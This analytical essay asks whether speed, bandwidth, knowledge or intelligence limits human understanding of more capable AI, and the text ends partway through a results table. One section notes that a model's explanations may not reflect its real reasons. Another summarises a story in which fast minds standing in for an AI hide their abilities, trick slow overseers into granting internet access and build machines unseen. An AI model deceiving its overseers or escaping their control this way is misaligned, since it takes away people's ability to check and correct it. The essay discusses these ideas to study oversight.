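# Speed, bandwidth and intelligence as limits on human understanding of more capable AI

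## The three explanations and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results that their users cannot always follow. Explanations for this fall into three groups. The first is that the system works too fast for a person to keep up (speed). The second is that it produces more than a person can take in (bandwidth). The third is that a person could not understand the ideas even if someone presented them slowly and briefly (intelligence).

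The remedy depends on which explanation is right in a given case. If the problem is speed, people can slow the system down or give reviewers more time. If the problem is volume, they need summaries, better notation or more readers. If the ideas themselves are too hard for people to understand, none of these measures helps, and people have to choose between relying on results they can check but not understand and doing without them.

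All three explanations have some basis in how computers differ from brains. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the advantages of machines that increase as computing power grows, with separate entries for input and output speed, internal processing speed and working memory (the small store in which a person holds and combines items at one moment). The report also mentions what such advantages already make possible, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

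Telling the explanations apart seems to matter more for oversight than for judging danger. In oversight, someone has to decide whether to pay for more reviewers or for better summaries, and a wrong diagnosis wastes the money. The argument about danger comes from a discussion of DragonGod's LessWrong post *Why do people think humans are stupid*, which asked whether an AI could have a thought that no human could ever understand. One commenter replied that if an AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity, it hardly matters whether its lead is in quantity or quality.

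Most of these systems are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A language model is a neural network, which computes an output from an input by multiplying and adding with a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Developers train the network by running a program that adjusts the parameters over a huge set of examples until the outputs score well. Because developers do not choose the parameters by hand, they can read every one and still not know how the model arrives at an answer.

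### Predicting, verifying and understanding

"Following" an AI system can mean at least three achievements, and people often have one without the others.

Prediction is knowing in advance what the system will do. Verification is establishing that a result is correct, with or without grasping why. Understanding is grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and use it in new cases. A chess player can predict that a strong program will beat her without predicting any of its moves. Anyone can verify a safe's combination by dialling it. Understanding does not guarantee prediction. Meteorologists know a good deal about why weather changes, yet Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses weather models as an example of forecasts that become less accurate the further ahead they go, because small errors in the starting observations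 grow.

A proof can be verified without being understood, and this difference matters most for what follows. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a proof can pass this check before any person has understood it. Larrey (2017), in *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?*, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with rule-books, looks up the characters that people pass in to him, and hands back correct answers in Chinese. Searle meant this as an argument about computers, and philosophers still dispute it, but it fairly describes a person who checks a very long proof line by line. That person can confirm that every step follows the rules and may still have no idea what the proof was about.

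### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual terms for the ways a machine could surpass people come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

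A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing thinker or organisation. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that it does best on tasks that can be split into parts for many workers to do at the same time.

Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Larrey objects that it is hard to say what "qualitatively" means, and Bostrom does rely on comparisons to explain it. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human ones, but they lack complex language. An older online *FAQ* on superintelligence similarly argues that speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human one.

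Bostrom's forms match the three explanations only loosely, because his forms describe the machine, while the explanations describe what the person fails to do. A qualitatively smarter system might find a two-line proof that any student can follow. People might also find it impossible in practice to follow a system whose thinking is only of human quality. A commenter on *Greg Egan and the incomprehensible* remarks that most people already can't understand one Einstein at normal speed, let alone thousands of them at a thousand times that speed. Bostrom also holds that each form could eventually build the others, so a system's form today is a poor guide to the trouble people will have with its work later.

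### Four gaps and their remedies

A better way to sort the failures is by what would cure them.

A *speed gap* is a failure to understand that would disappear if the person had enough time. The remedy is to give the person that time, but the delay can be a major drawback. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which would see a dropped teacup take several hours to reach the carpet. If a person asked for ten minutes to read something, that mind would experience the wait as 69 days. Anyone whose competitors do not wait will feel pressure to skip the ten minutes.

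A *bandwidth gap* is a failure to understand because there is more material than a person can take in. Shortening the material would close the gap, and so would helping people take in more of it, for example with a good diagram or by dividing the reading among a team.

An *intelligence gap* is a failure that persists after unlimited time, the best explanation and all the needed background.

The word "background" in that definition suggests a fourth explanation, a *knowledge gap*, in which a person fails to understand because they lack background that someone could teach them. This is easy to mistake for lack of intelligence. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* argues that explanations fail because speakers tend to underestimate how far the listener's starting point is from their conclusion. In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, a writer who had failed to explain his ideas about AI concludes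 that he would first have to explain the foundations he had worked out years before, "without which nothing else would make sense". His listeners had not learned those foundations, which doesn't mean they were slow or unintelligent.

These definitions also provide a test, which is to supply the remedy and see whether the person then understands. If an hour's teaching works, the person had a knowledge gap, but a failure shows only that this teaching didn't work, because nobody can supply unlimited time or be sure that a given explanation is the best one. An intelligence gap is therefore diagnosed by elimination, and a better explanation could later overturn the diagnosis. The diagnosis is also relative to a person, and whether any idea is beyond every human mind is a separate dispute. One piece of work can present the same reader with several gaps at once.

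### One argument in three versions

Suppose an AI system advises an engineer to close a bridge, and gives her its argument.

In one version, the system shows a reader an argument of ten elementary steps for one second, and she understands none of it. When someone saves the text and gives her ten minutes, she follows it completely. The argument is the same both times, so the gap is only one of speed.

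Now suppose the argument has a million steps, each as easy as adding two loads. At ten seconds a step, she needs ten million seconds, or about 2,800 hours, which is well over a year of working days. If she puts in the hours, she will have verified the advice, but she probably won't have understood it. She may be unable to say which of the million additions mattered, or whether the next bridge along the river has the same fault. More time is enough for verification here, but understanding requires compression, which means restating the same content in less space, often by introducing a new concept. An example might be "A seized bearing has shifted the weight onto the east pier." If a sentence like that exists and enables her to understand the advice, the gap was one of bandwidth.

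Sometimes no such sentence exists. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result of this kind about explanations of a model's entire behaviour. A small language model with seven billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, comes to 56 billion bits, while a person who reads day and night gets through roughly 4 billion bits a year. The file describes the model completely and would take some fourteen years to read. Their theorem gives a lower limit on how far anyone can shorten such a description:

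length of the explanation + E[log perplexity] ≥ E[C(Y | X)], up to small terms

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the right outputs, so a good model has low perplexity. C(Y | X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an output Y given its input X, which is the length of the shortest program that turns X into Y. E is the average over the situations in which the model works. If those situations are complex and the model is good, the right-hand side is large and the perplexity term is small, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang also address the objection that a long text can be easy to read if it is repetitive. The string 01 repeated a million times is long and easy to read, but a one-line program produces it, so it also has a short explanation.

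The theorem covers explanations that are completely faithful to what the model would do on every input. The engineer has asked about one bridge, and the theorem does not rule out a short, true account of that one decision.

The third version of the argument has a single step. The bridge is unsafe because of a combination of seven conditions: temperature, wind, river level, traffic, corrosion, the age of the bolts and the position of a bearing. Each changes what the others imply. The engineer can read the list in a few seconds and study it for as long as she likes, but by the time she has taken the seventh condition into account, she has lost track of the first. More time does not obviously help, and the message is already short.

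There is a good case for calling this a limit of capacity. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) separates the rules a person knows from the working space she needs to apply them. It cites the psychologist George Miller's classic figure of about seven items for that space and points out that people extend it with paper. On this view, the engineer can reason well enough but lacks working space. DragonGod's post makes the strongest version of the argument, that a capable person with pen, paper and enough time can grasp anything computable.

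She can certainly verify the system's verdict on paper. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations, and she can work through them in a table. But the table will not by itself show her why that combination is the dangerous one. To understand that, she has to consider the conditions together in her head, and there were too many for her to keep in mind at once.

Working-memory capacity is hard to separate from intelligence. Standard intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales include working-memory tasks, like repeating digits backwards, so people with more working memory score higher partly for that reason. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations run to about three causes and six steps, a limit Klein thinks may come from working memory. Sotala also warns against picturing working memory as a chip that could be swapped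 for a bigger one. Differences between people may reflect how well they tell relevant information from irrelevant, which sounds more like thinking than storage. *Are human brains universal* raises the possibility that a mind with a larger working memory could learn abstractions too big to fit in a human brain, in which case more working memory would amount to a difference in kind.

The test by remedy helps here, though only partly, because teaching can change how much working memory a step needs. Sotala describes research in which children learning an instrument progressed faster if they already played another one, perhaps because reading the notes had become automatic and no longer took up working memory. Similarly, the engineer might learn a concept that combines three of her seven conditions into one, leaving her five things to hold in mind. Or someone might find a way to break the step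 up. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) defines understanding a move as splitting it into a chain of steps that each fit within human capacity. Where no such chain exists, people can only memorise the result. So the seven-part step is an intelligence gap for this engineer only if its conditions can't be merged and the step can't be split, which one failed attempt cannot establish.

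### Two confounds

All this assumes that the system has made a fair attempt to explain itself. It may not have, for either of two reasons.

The system may never have been trained to explain anything. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to win from human games and games against itself, and it output only moves. Experts first took one of those moves for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* treats the move as evidence that the reasons of a far more powerful system are physically inaccessible to people. The example doesn't establish that, because a program that can't state its reasons will baffle people whether or not they could grasp those reasons. The experts' change of mind also counts against the claim.

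There is some reason to expect the same problem in systems other than Go programs. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little per second and must use it well. A machine with fast input and output may not need such abstractions, or may form different ones. If so, the system may never have needed the kind of short explanation a reader wants. Genewein and colleagues add that training on human writing seems to give models human concepts to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

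The other confound is that an explanation may not give the system's real reasons. A language model explains its own answer the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. The engineer might read a clear paragraph about a seized bearing when the date stamp on an inspection photograph actually drove the output. She would then understand the paragraph but be wrong about the system. An unfaithful explanation can therefore hide a gap in understanding, whereas a lack of training in explanation makes the gap look deeper than it is. An incomplete explanation is a milder fault, because it can leave things out without naming a false cause. By Suzuki and Wang's theorem, any readable account of everything a good model does in a complex setting must be incomplete.

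One way to catch a false account is to use it to predict the system's advice on altered reports. If the bearing was the reason for the advice, the advice should change when the report describes a sound bearing but not when only the date stamp changes. How much a false account matters depends on what the person wants to understand. A mathematical proof is good or bad whatever went on inside the system that wrote it, so a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true doesn't need to know how the system found the proof. But the engineer needs a true account of the system's reasons if she is going to trust its advice about the next bridge.

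## Whether some ideas lie beyond any human mind

One claim is that some true ideas are beyond every human being, whatever the time, teaching and tools. This is much stronger than saying that one engineer cannot follow an argument, since a better-trained colleague may be able to. If the claim is true, some intelligence gaps are permanent. Otherwise, every failure to understand an AI system is due to too little time, too much material or missing background, although the time needed may be extremely long.

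### People as universal explainers

The best-known case against such ideas comes from David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers, which means that people can understand anything that has an explanation at all. His argument has five steps:

1. To understand something is to have an explanation of it, and every thinker reaches explanations in the same way, by guessing and then criticising the guesses.
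2. Thinking is a form of computation.
3. Some computers are universal. Given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and the human brain is one of them.
4. A machine can therefore exceed a brain only in speed and memory.
5. People can make up both differences with technology, as they have done since they invented writing.

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) concludes from this that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (a machine that thinks as generally as a person) can think. The third step needs a qualification, because no real device has unlimited memory. Deutsch accepted this in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where he explained to Walker that his own computer has finite memory and will eventually break down, but behaves like a universal machine as long as he doesn't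 run into those limits.

In the book, Deutsch also responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that parts of reality are beyond the capacity of human brains. If that capacity is speed and memory, Deutsch argues, computers can supply it. If it is anything else, he says, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. The second half of this reply doesn't seem to follow. A fact could have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp but human minds cannot. Deutsch assumes that whatever is explicable is explicable to people, which is the point in dispute.

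A different brain might also have special circuits for a certain kind of idea. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers that any such circuit affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that produced the same signals would do the same job and could be fitted to a person born without the circuit. This is reasonable, but it means that some people might need to be altered before they could have the idea.

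Deutsch's remarks on apes in the same interview raise a bigger difficulty. He guesses that an ape's brain, despite having much less memory than a human's, could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. In that case an ape already has adequate hardware and still cannot understand quantum mechanics, because it has the wrong program. So universal hardware is not enough, and the argument depends on the human program being as general as any program could be. Deutsch defends this less firmly in the book than the claim about hardware. He allows that thinking machines might come in several levels of generality, and assumes only tentatively that they do not.

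Patel also pressed Deutsch about humans, pointing out that more than a fifth of American adults cannot total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that these adults could learn quantum computing, but that they lack the surrounding culture and a reason to acquire it, much as an English speaker with no pressing need for Mandarin never learns it. This explanation treats their failure as a very large knowledge gap. Nobody has confirmed it, because the test would require giving the same people a different upbringing.

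### Running a program by hand

An example makes the step from computing to understanding easier to judge. To produce one word, a language model with seven billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 14 billion calculations. If the engineer from the bridge example did them with pencil and paper, at ten seconds each and without stopping, she would need about 4,400 years to get the first word of the model's advice.

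The definition of universality allows any finite time, so this delay does not rule it out. If she lived long enough to finish, she could state the model's output without running the model, and she would have verified that the parameters lead to it. But each step would have been arithmetic, such as multiplying 0.3 by 1.7, and none would have involved a bridge. She could not explain the model's advice or say what would change it, and she would have to start again for the next bridge.

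Hand calculation sometimes leads to understanding. A person told to keep adding successive odd numbers, starting from 1, gets 1, 4, 9, 16 and may notice that these are the square numbers. If she then draws each odd number as an L-shaped border around a square of dots, she can see why the pattern never fails. But she was only told to add, and being able to do that did not guarantee that she would think of the squares or the drawing.

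Deutsch would probably agree with much of this. He uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations, and he says that ordinary programs have no idea what they are doing. He believes people can run any program and can also guess at explanations. The theory of universal computers supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that human guessing will reach every explanation.

He could make the stronger reply that the engineer could work through the entire process by which a more capable machine came to understand bridges, instead of just the calculation of its answer. The understanding would then exist somewhere, perhaps in the combination of her and her stacks of paper. But if a colleague asked her why the bridge was unsafe, she would have to go back to the stacks. For her to understand it herself, the process would have to become part of her own thinking. One participant in an online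 discussion of Deutsch's book accepts that gradual additions to his brain might achieve this, but says his enhanced self still could not explain the result to his present self, any more than he could have explained semiconductor physics to himself at five.

### Cognitive closure and the chimpanzee analogy

Several philosophers and scientists hold that human understanding has fixed limits. The philosopher Boudry, who criticizes this view, calls them the New Mysterians and includes the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker among them.

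The most developed version of this idea is Colin McGinn's theory of cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to something if none of its ways of forming concepts can let it understand that thing. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) lists his examples as the relation between mind and body, the nature of the self, and free will. McGinn thinks all three have ordinary scientific answers that people cannot reach.

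His reasoning about mind and body is roughly as follows. People know their experiences by introspection and know brains by observing them. Introspection reveals nothing about neurons, and observing a brain reveals only more matter arranged in space. Neither source provides the concept that would connect the two, and people have no third source. The last premise looks the weakest, because physicists arrived at curved spacetime through mathematics, without introspecting or observing it, and it is not obvious why a theory of consciousness couldn't come about in a similar way. Deutsch expects one, and said in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* that nothing worth understanding, including consciousness, will remain a mystery for ever.

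Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people have some idea how to investigate, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when someone first asked them. He expects mysteries because the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from little evidence also restricts which languages the child can learn, and the human capacity for forming theories probably works the same way. In his example, rats can learn complicated mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

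Fodor calls a mind epistemically bounded if its structure rules out some thoughts, and he argues that any mind with a definite structure must be bounded. This may well be true, but it does not show whether the excluded thoughts include anything that people want to know. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, objects that writers often infer from biology that some ideas are closed to human minds, when it remains unclear exactly how human genes constrain scientific theories.

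The chimpanzee analogy supports the same conclusion without relying on a theory of concepts. According to HuffPost's *Will We Ever Figure It Out?*, Rees told a gathering at Google's headquarters that chimpanzees cannot even appreciate the issues in quantum mechanics, let alone resolve them. Humans also evolved, so they presumably have limits too and are as unaware of them as chimpanzees are of theirs.

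The analogy with chimpanzees has some force, because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had reached the top of the scale with the first species to do physics. But people, unlike chimpanzees, can write down questions they can't answer, invent notation for them and pass both on to later generations, so they may have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not. One commenter on LessWrong replied by asking which part of this reasoning a chimpanzee could not have used about an ant. Another asked what people would observe if an idea were beyond all of them. They might find a result that works but that nobody can explain, or they might notice nothing. The lack of a confirmed example is therefore only weak evidence that such ideas do not exist.

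### Notation, tools and other people

Vlerick and Boudry reply to McGinn by distinguishing representational access, the ability to state the correct theory, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive feel for what the theory describes. People may still be able to discover and write down a theory that they find impossible to imagine.

The fact that nobody can picture something is not a sufficient reason to conclude that there is an intelligence gap, because people may still understand it in the sense of being able to explain, adapt and use it. In quantum mechanics, for example, most physicists cannot picture what an electron is doing between measurements, and they disagree about what the equations imply. But they can explain why one material conducts electricity and another does not, and they can adapt that explanation to a material that nobody has made yet.

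The second part of the reply concerns aids to thinking. Boudry and colleagues (2020), in *The end of science?*, contrast bare brains with scaffolded ones, which work with tools, notation and other people. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* compares these aids to scientific instruments. Physicists use instruments to detect X-rays and gravitational waves, which human senses cannot detect. Similarly, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper with a method they learned at school. Because people can combine such aids without any obvious limit, Boudry and colleagues place the burden of proof on the mysterians, who would have to show that no possible combination brings a solution any closer.

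Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody can check every tool on an open-ended list. The demand is a fair answer to McGinn, who claims to have identified particular closed problems, but it doesn't show that the right tool always exists.

Whether a tool widens understanding also depends on what it does. Good notation breaks a problem into pieces that a person can think about, while a calculator does the thinking step for them. If a person who consults an AI system counts as a scaffolded mind, then by definition people can solve whatever the AI can solve, and the claim about human reach becomes trivial. Scaffolding widens understanding only if the person can explain the result afterwards without asking the tool again. Relying on colleagues raises a similar problem, because a thousand specialists can produce a correct design that none of them understands as a whole.

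### When a difference of degree is large enough

DragonGod, whose LessWrong posts defend a view close to Deutsch's, argues that the average person's mind is closer to the best possible machine's than to a honeybee's. Human civilisation can launch rockets, which chimpanzees never will. DragonGod cannot think of anything comparably useful that a superintelligence could do but people could not within the lifetime of the universe. On this view, the machine would have more memory, run faster and follow many lines of thought at once, but it would solve the same problems sooner. DragonGod concedes that an ant's brain may also be universal as hardware, but replies that nobody can teach an ant to use that universality.

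Some commenters objected to the idea of a threshold. One asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why ten points fewer would rule it out when ten points more would add only speed. DragonGod answered that the claim concerns the basic architecture of the human brain, not particular people. This claim is much weaker than it first appears, because it implies only that some human could eventually grasp an idea, which is little help to the reader who has to act on it.

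Other critics agree that the difference is one of degree but deny that it is therefore small. DragonGod allows that a machine might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human mathematicians centuries. An engineer who has to decide this year whether to close a bridge cannot use an explanation that would take people centuries to work through, so for her decision it might as well be beyond any human mind. Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind still matters to people who want to narrow the gap, because teaching and compression can help only with ideas that human minds are able to grasp.

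Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, illustrates a difference of degree in his story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans play the part of the machine. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change carries one binary digit. After about a month and a half, astronomers have 4,194,304 digits, which form a grid. The next grid arrives ten years later. By then scientists have guessed that the grids are pictures of objects in a space with more dimensions than ours, and by the third grid they have a fairly good physics of that space.

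Eventually people conclude that they live in a simulation and that the aliens who run it, and who sent the message, are slow and not very bright. The humans hide their abilities, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, work out alien biochemistry and have an unsuspecting alien mix the ingredients for self-assembling machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

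In Yudkowsky's story, the aliens never find out what is happening, though the humans' plan contains no idea that one human scientist could not teach another. The humans succeed mostly because of their speed and numbers. But Yudkowsky also makes the aliens less intelligent and has the humans deceive them, so we can't tell from the story how much each factor matters. The story illustrates a speed gap that the aliens don't close in time, but it gives no reason to believe that some ideas are beyond a whole species.

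Yudkowsky also argues that people learn far less from evidence than they could. One binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 22 well-chosen digits can pick one hypothesis out of four million. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

Some fields limit what any mind can achieve much more than others do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends a reliable forecast by only about ten days. This limit applies to any physical mind, so a person who cannot forecast such a system does not necessarily lack an idea that a machine has.

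### Short theorems with enormous proofs

In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced what is now called his speed-up theorem, which says that some theorems have only enormous proofs in one formal system but short proofs in a stronger one. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a standard system for the whole numbers.

One example is the self-referring sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic that uses fewer than N symbols," where N is a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

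If such a short proof existed, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove it false by checking that proof. Peano arithmetic would then have proved both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent (free of contradictions), the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can even prove it, by checking that no string of fewer than N symbols is a proof of the sentence. But that proof must have at least N symbols, far more than anyone could write down in the observable universe.

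Now add one axiom, "Peano arithmetic is consistent". The reasoning in the last paragraph becomes a proof in the new system, and a logician can write it out in manageable length. Gödel's result is general. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. Some theorems will satisfy

shortest proof in the weaker system > f(shortest proof in the stronger system)

Harvey Friedman, another logician, found such a theorem about branching diagrams rather than proofs. Roughly, the theorem is that in any long enough sequence of diagrams whose sizes grow slowly, an earlier one fits inside a later one. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has more symbols than the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. But it has a short proof in a system that also allows reasoning about infinite sets of numbers.

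This limits how much better wording can compress an argument. An editor may be unable to shorten a million-step argument because no shorter one exists within the assumptions that the reader accepts. A new principle could shorten it drastically, but the reader would then have to decide whether to accept the principle. Her old system may be unable to help, since Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If an AI system gave her a two-page proof from an unfamiliar axiom, she could verify every step and still have no good reason to believe the conclusion.

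The theorem doesn't settle whether people could come to understand the principle. In the examples above they can, because human logicians found the short proofs. Gödel compared formal systems with each other, and mathematicians can move between them. A more capable machine would still face the problem, because every stronger system has its own short theorems with enormous proofs. The theorem also doesn't show how often this happens with results that mathematicians care about, and the proofs of those results are better evidence of that.

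### The observer-budget argument

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* tries to derive a limit on human understanding from physics. It starts from Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. A brain has a limited power supply, so it can erase only so many bits per second. The paper turns this into a budget B for the complexity of a single step of thought:

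B ≈ P / (k T ln 2) × Δt

P is the thinker's maximum power, T is its temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and Δt is the duration of the step. A more powerful system has a larger budget, so it can take in as one step what a person experiences as an opaque process. People can then check that the system's moves succeed, but they are physically unable to understand why.

The formula does not support this conclusion. The paper assumes that the human brain runs on 20 watts, which at body temperature gives a budget of about 7 × 10²¹ bits for one second. A seven-billion-parameter language model occupies 56 billion bits, so the budget would cover more than a hundred billion copies of it every second. Landauer's principle therefore isn't what prevents people from understanding such a model. Working memory, which holds only a handful of items, is a much tighter limit than heat. The budget also grows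 with Δt, so a person who takes twice as long has twice the budget. By the paper's formula, the obstacle looks like a speed gap.

The paper's logic also has a problem. The abstract claims a proof that physics limits the complexity of each step, but the body of the paper introduces the limit as a postulate. The paper also allows small steps to add up, so a thinker can reach any state that a chain of steps within the limit leads to, and can represent very complex things by combining simple parts. The reasons behind a stronger system's strategy are therefore beyond human understanding only if the strategy is irreducible, so that no such chain exists.

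But any computer program can be broken into a chain of steps that a person can manage, because a person can work through the program by hand. If any such chain counts as understanding, the engineer with her 14 billion sums understands the model, and nothing a computer does is beyond people. Otherwise, the paper needs a stricter definition of understanding, which it doesn't give. Such a definition might limit the length of the chain or require each step to be about the subject rather than about arithmetic.

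One of the paper's examples is a superintelligence that could know the motion of a trillion molecules as a single fact. This example is also doubtful, because molecular motion in a gas is chaotic, and Heninger and Johnson's argument implies that no physical mind could predict it in detail for long.

A weaker version of the argument may still hold. Some strategies could consist of so many unrelated details that no short account would be accurate, and a thinker with a larger working memory might handle them better than any person. But *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* also argues that abstract principles require few resources and are available to minds of every size. If so, people might still understand at least the general reasons behind a move. Professional Go players have adopted openings from AI programs, although a player can copy an opening without knowing why it works.

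## Speed, memory and intelligence differences between people

Psychologists have measured speed, memory and general intelligence in the same people, but nobody has compared a person with a far more capable machine in this way. The differences between people are small by comparison and can't show how large the gap between a person and such a machine would be. But they give some evidence on whether speed, memory and intelligence can be separated, and whether extra time makes up for lower ability.

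### What general intelligence measures

Intelligence tests include tasks as different as defining words, repeating digits backwards, mentally rotating a shape and finding the missing piece of a pattern. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single general factor, g, on which every test depends to some degree.

Researchers calculate g by finding the one hypothetical quantity that best accounts for the correlations between tests. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together, with 0 meaning no connection. If vocabulary correlates 0.8 with g and digit memory correlates 0.5 with it, the two tests should correlate about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with each other. An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a simpler overall score. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard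 deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

None of this shows that g is a single thing in the brain. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that g summarises test scores without causing them, just as socioeconomic status summarises income, education and social position. They propose that many tests draw on the same few processes for controlling attention. Weak attention lowers a person's scores on all of these tests. A person with strong attention is limited more by specific abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, which vary separately.

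Their theory explains the finding that correlations between tests are weaker among high scorers. If it is right, very intelligent people have fewer bottlenecks rather than more of a single general ability, and it is doubtful that the same scale extends above the human range.

### Faster brain responses and higher scores

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to react slightly faster. Schubert (2015) cites a review of 172 studies in which measures of mental speed and intelligence had an average correlation of −0.24. The correlation is negative because higher scores go with shorter reaction times. The two measures share only about 6% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation.

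Timing the brain directly produced a much stronger result. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 122 adults aged 18 to 60 as they did three very easy tasks, such as pressing a key to show whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen. The participants repeated the tasks about eight months later and took intelligence tests in between. After each stimulus, the recording shows a series of peaks. The early peaks, at roughly 100 to 130 milliseconds, reflect seeing the stimulus. The later ones, at roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds, reflect processes such as evaluating it and updating memory.

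The timing of the later peaks correlated −0.89 with g, or about 80% of the variation. The timing of the early peaks correlated weakly in the other direction (0.33), so people with higher scores were slightly slower at that stage. If intelligence depended on the speed of the whole brain, they should have been faster throughout.

The figure of −0.89 comes from a statistical model that removes measurement error and anything peculiar to one task or session, so it is not a correlation between raw measurements. Correlations that high are rare in psychology, and the researchers themselves now think theirs was probably an overestimate. In *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 148 new participants and found correlations from −0.49 to −0.78, depending on how they processed the recordings.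 That is still a substantial connection, accounting for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the variation.

The people in these studies differ from each other in speed much less than people differ from computers. In the digit task, the last peak came 374 milliseconds after the digit on average, with a standard deviation of 75, so a participant one standard deviation faster than average reached it about a fifth sooner. We can't tell from these data what a mind ten thousand times as fast would be like.

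A correlation also does not show whether speed causes intelligence. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested this by giving 47 people nicotine through the skin to raise their speed. Each participant was tested on both nicotine and a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was being given. Nicotine shortened reaction times and made the last of the brain responses come earlier, but intelligence test scores did not change significantly. According to *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment, the drug accounted for about 8% of the variation in reaction times and 12% in the timing of the brain response.

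This is evidence against the idea that a faster brain is automatically more intelligent, but it isn't conclusive. The p-value for the test scores was 0.078, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if nicotine did nothing. That misses the usual 5% threshold, but a small effect remains possible. The increase in speed was also modest and temporary, and an adult who is faster for an afternoon has fewer chances to learn than a child who is faster for years. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) describes research on children and adolescents in which gains in speed seem to drive gains in working memory, which in turn drive gains in reasoning.

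Schubert and Frischkorn think that the wiring of the brain's networks affects both speed and intelligence. Mashburn, Barnett and Engle (2023), in *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence*, argue that attention is a more fundamental mechanism than speed. Tsukahara (2025) reports that differences in attention control statistically explain why one common measure of mental speed predicts reasoning. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, instead attribute what attention tests have in common to speed.

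By some estimates, working memory also accounts for about 80% of the variation in intelligence. Speed and memory can't each explain 80% independently, so they must overlap heavily. Speed, memory and intelligence are therefore hard to separate in people, and a low score on one rarely reflects that ability alone. In a computer, by contrast, an engineer can double the memory without changing the speed.

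### Extra time on reasoning tests

A more direct way to look for a speed gap is to give people more time. Gonthier (2023) did this in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, with 295 French university students and 18 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the student chooses the missing figure from eight options. The problems get harder as the test goes on. Gonthier randomly assigned the students to no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes.

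The averages in the table below are Gonthier's. The other two columns are estimates for students two standard deviations below and above their group's average, based on the averages and the spread of scores.

| Time limit | Average solved (of 18) | Low scorer | High scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 3.6 | 17.3 |
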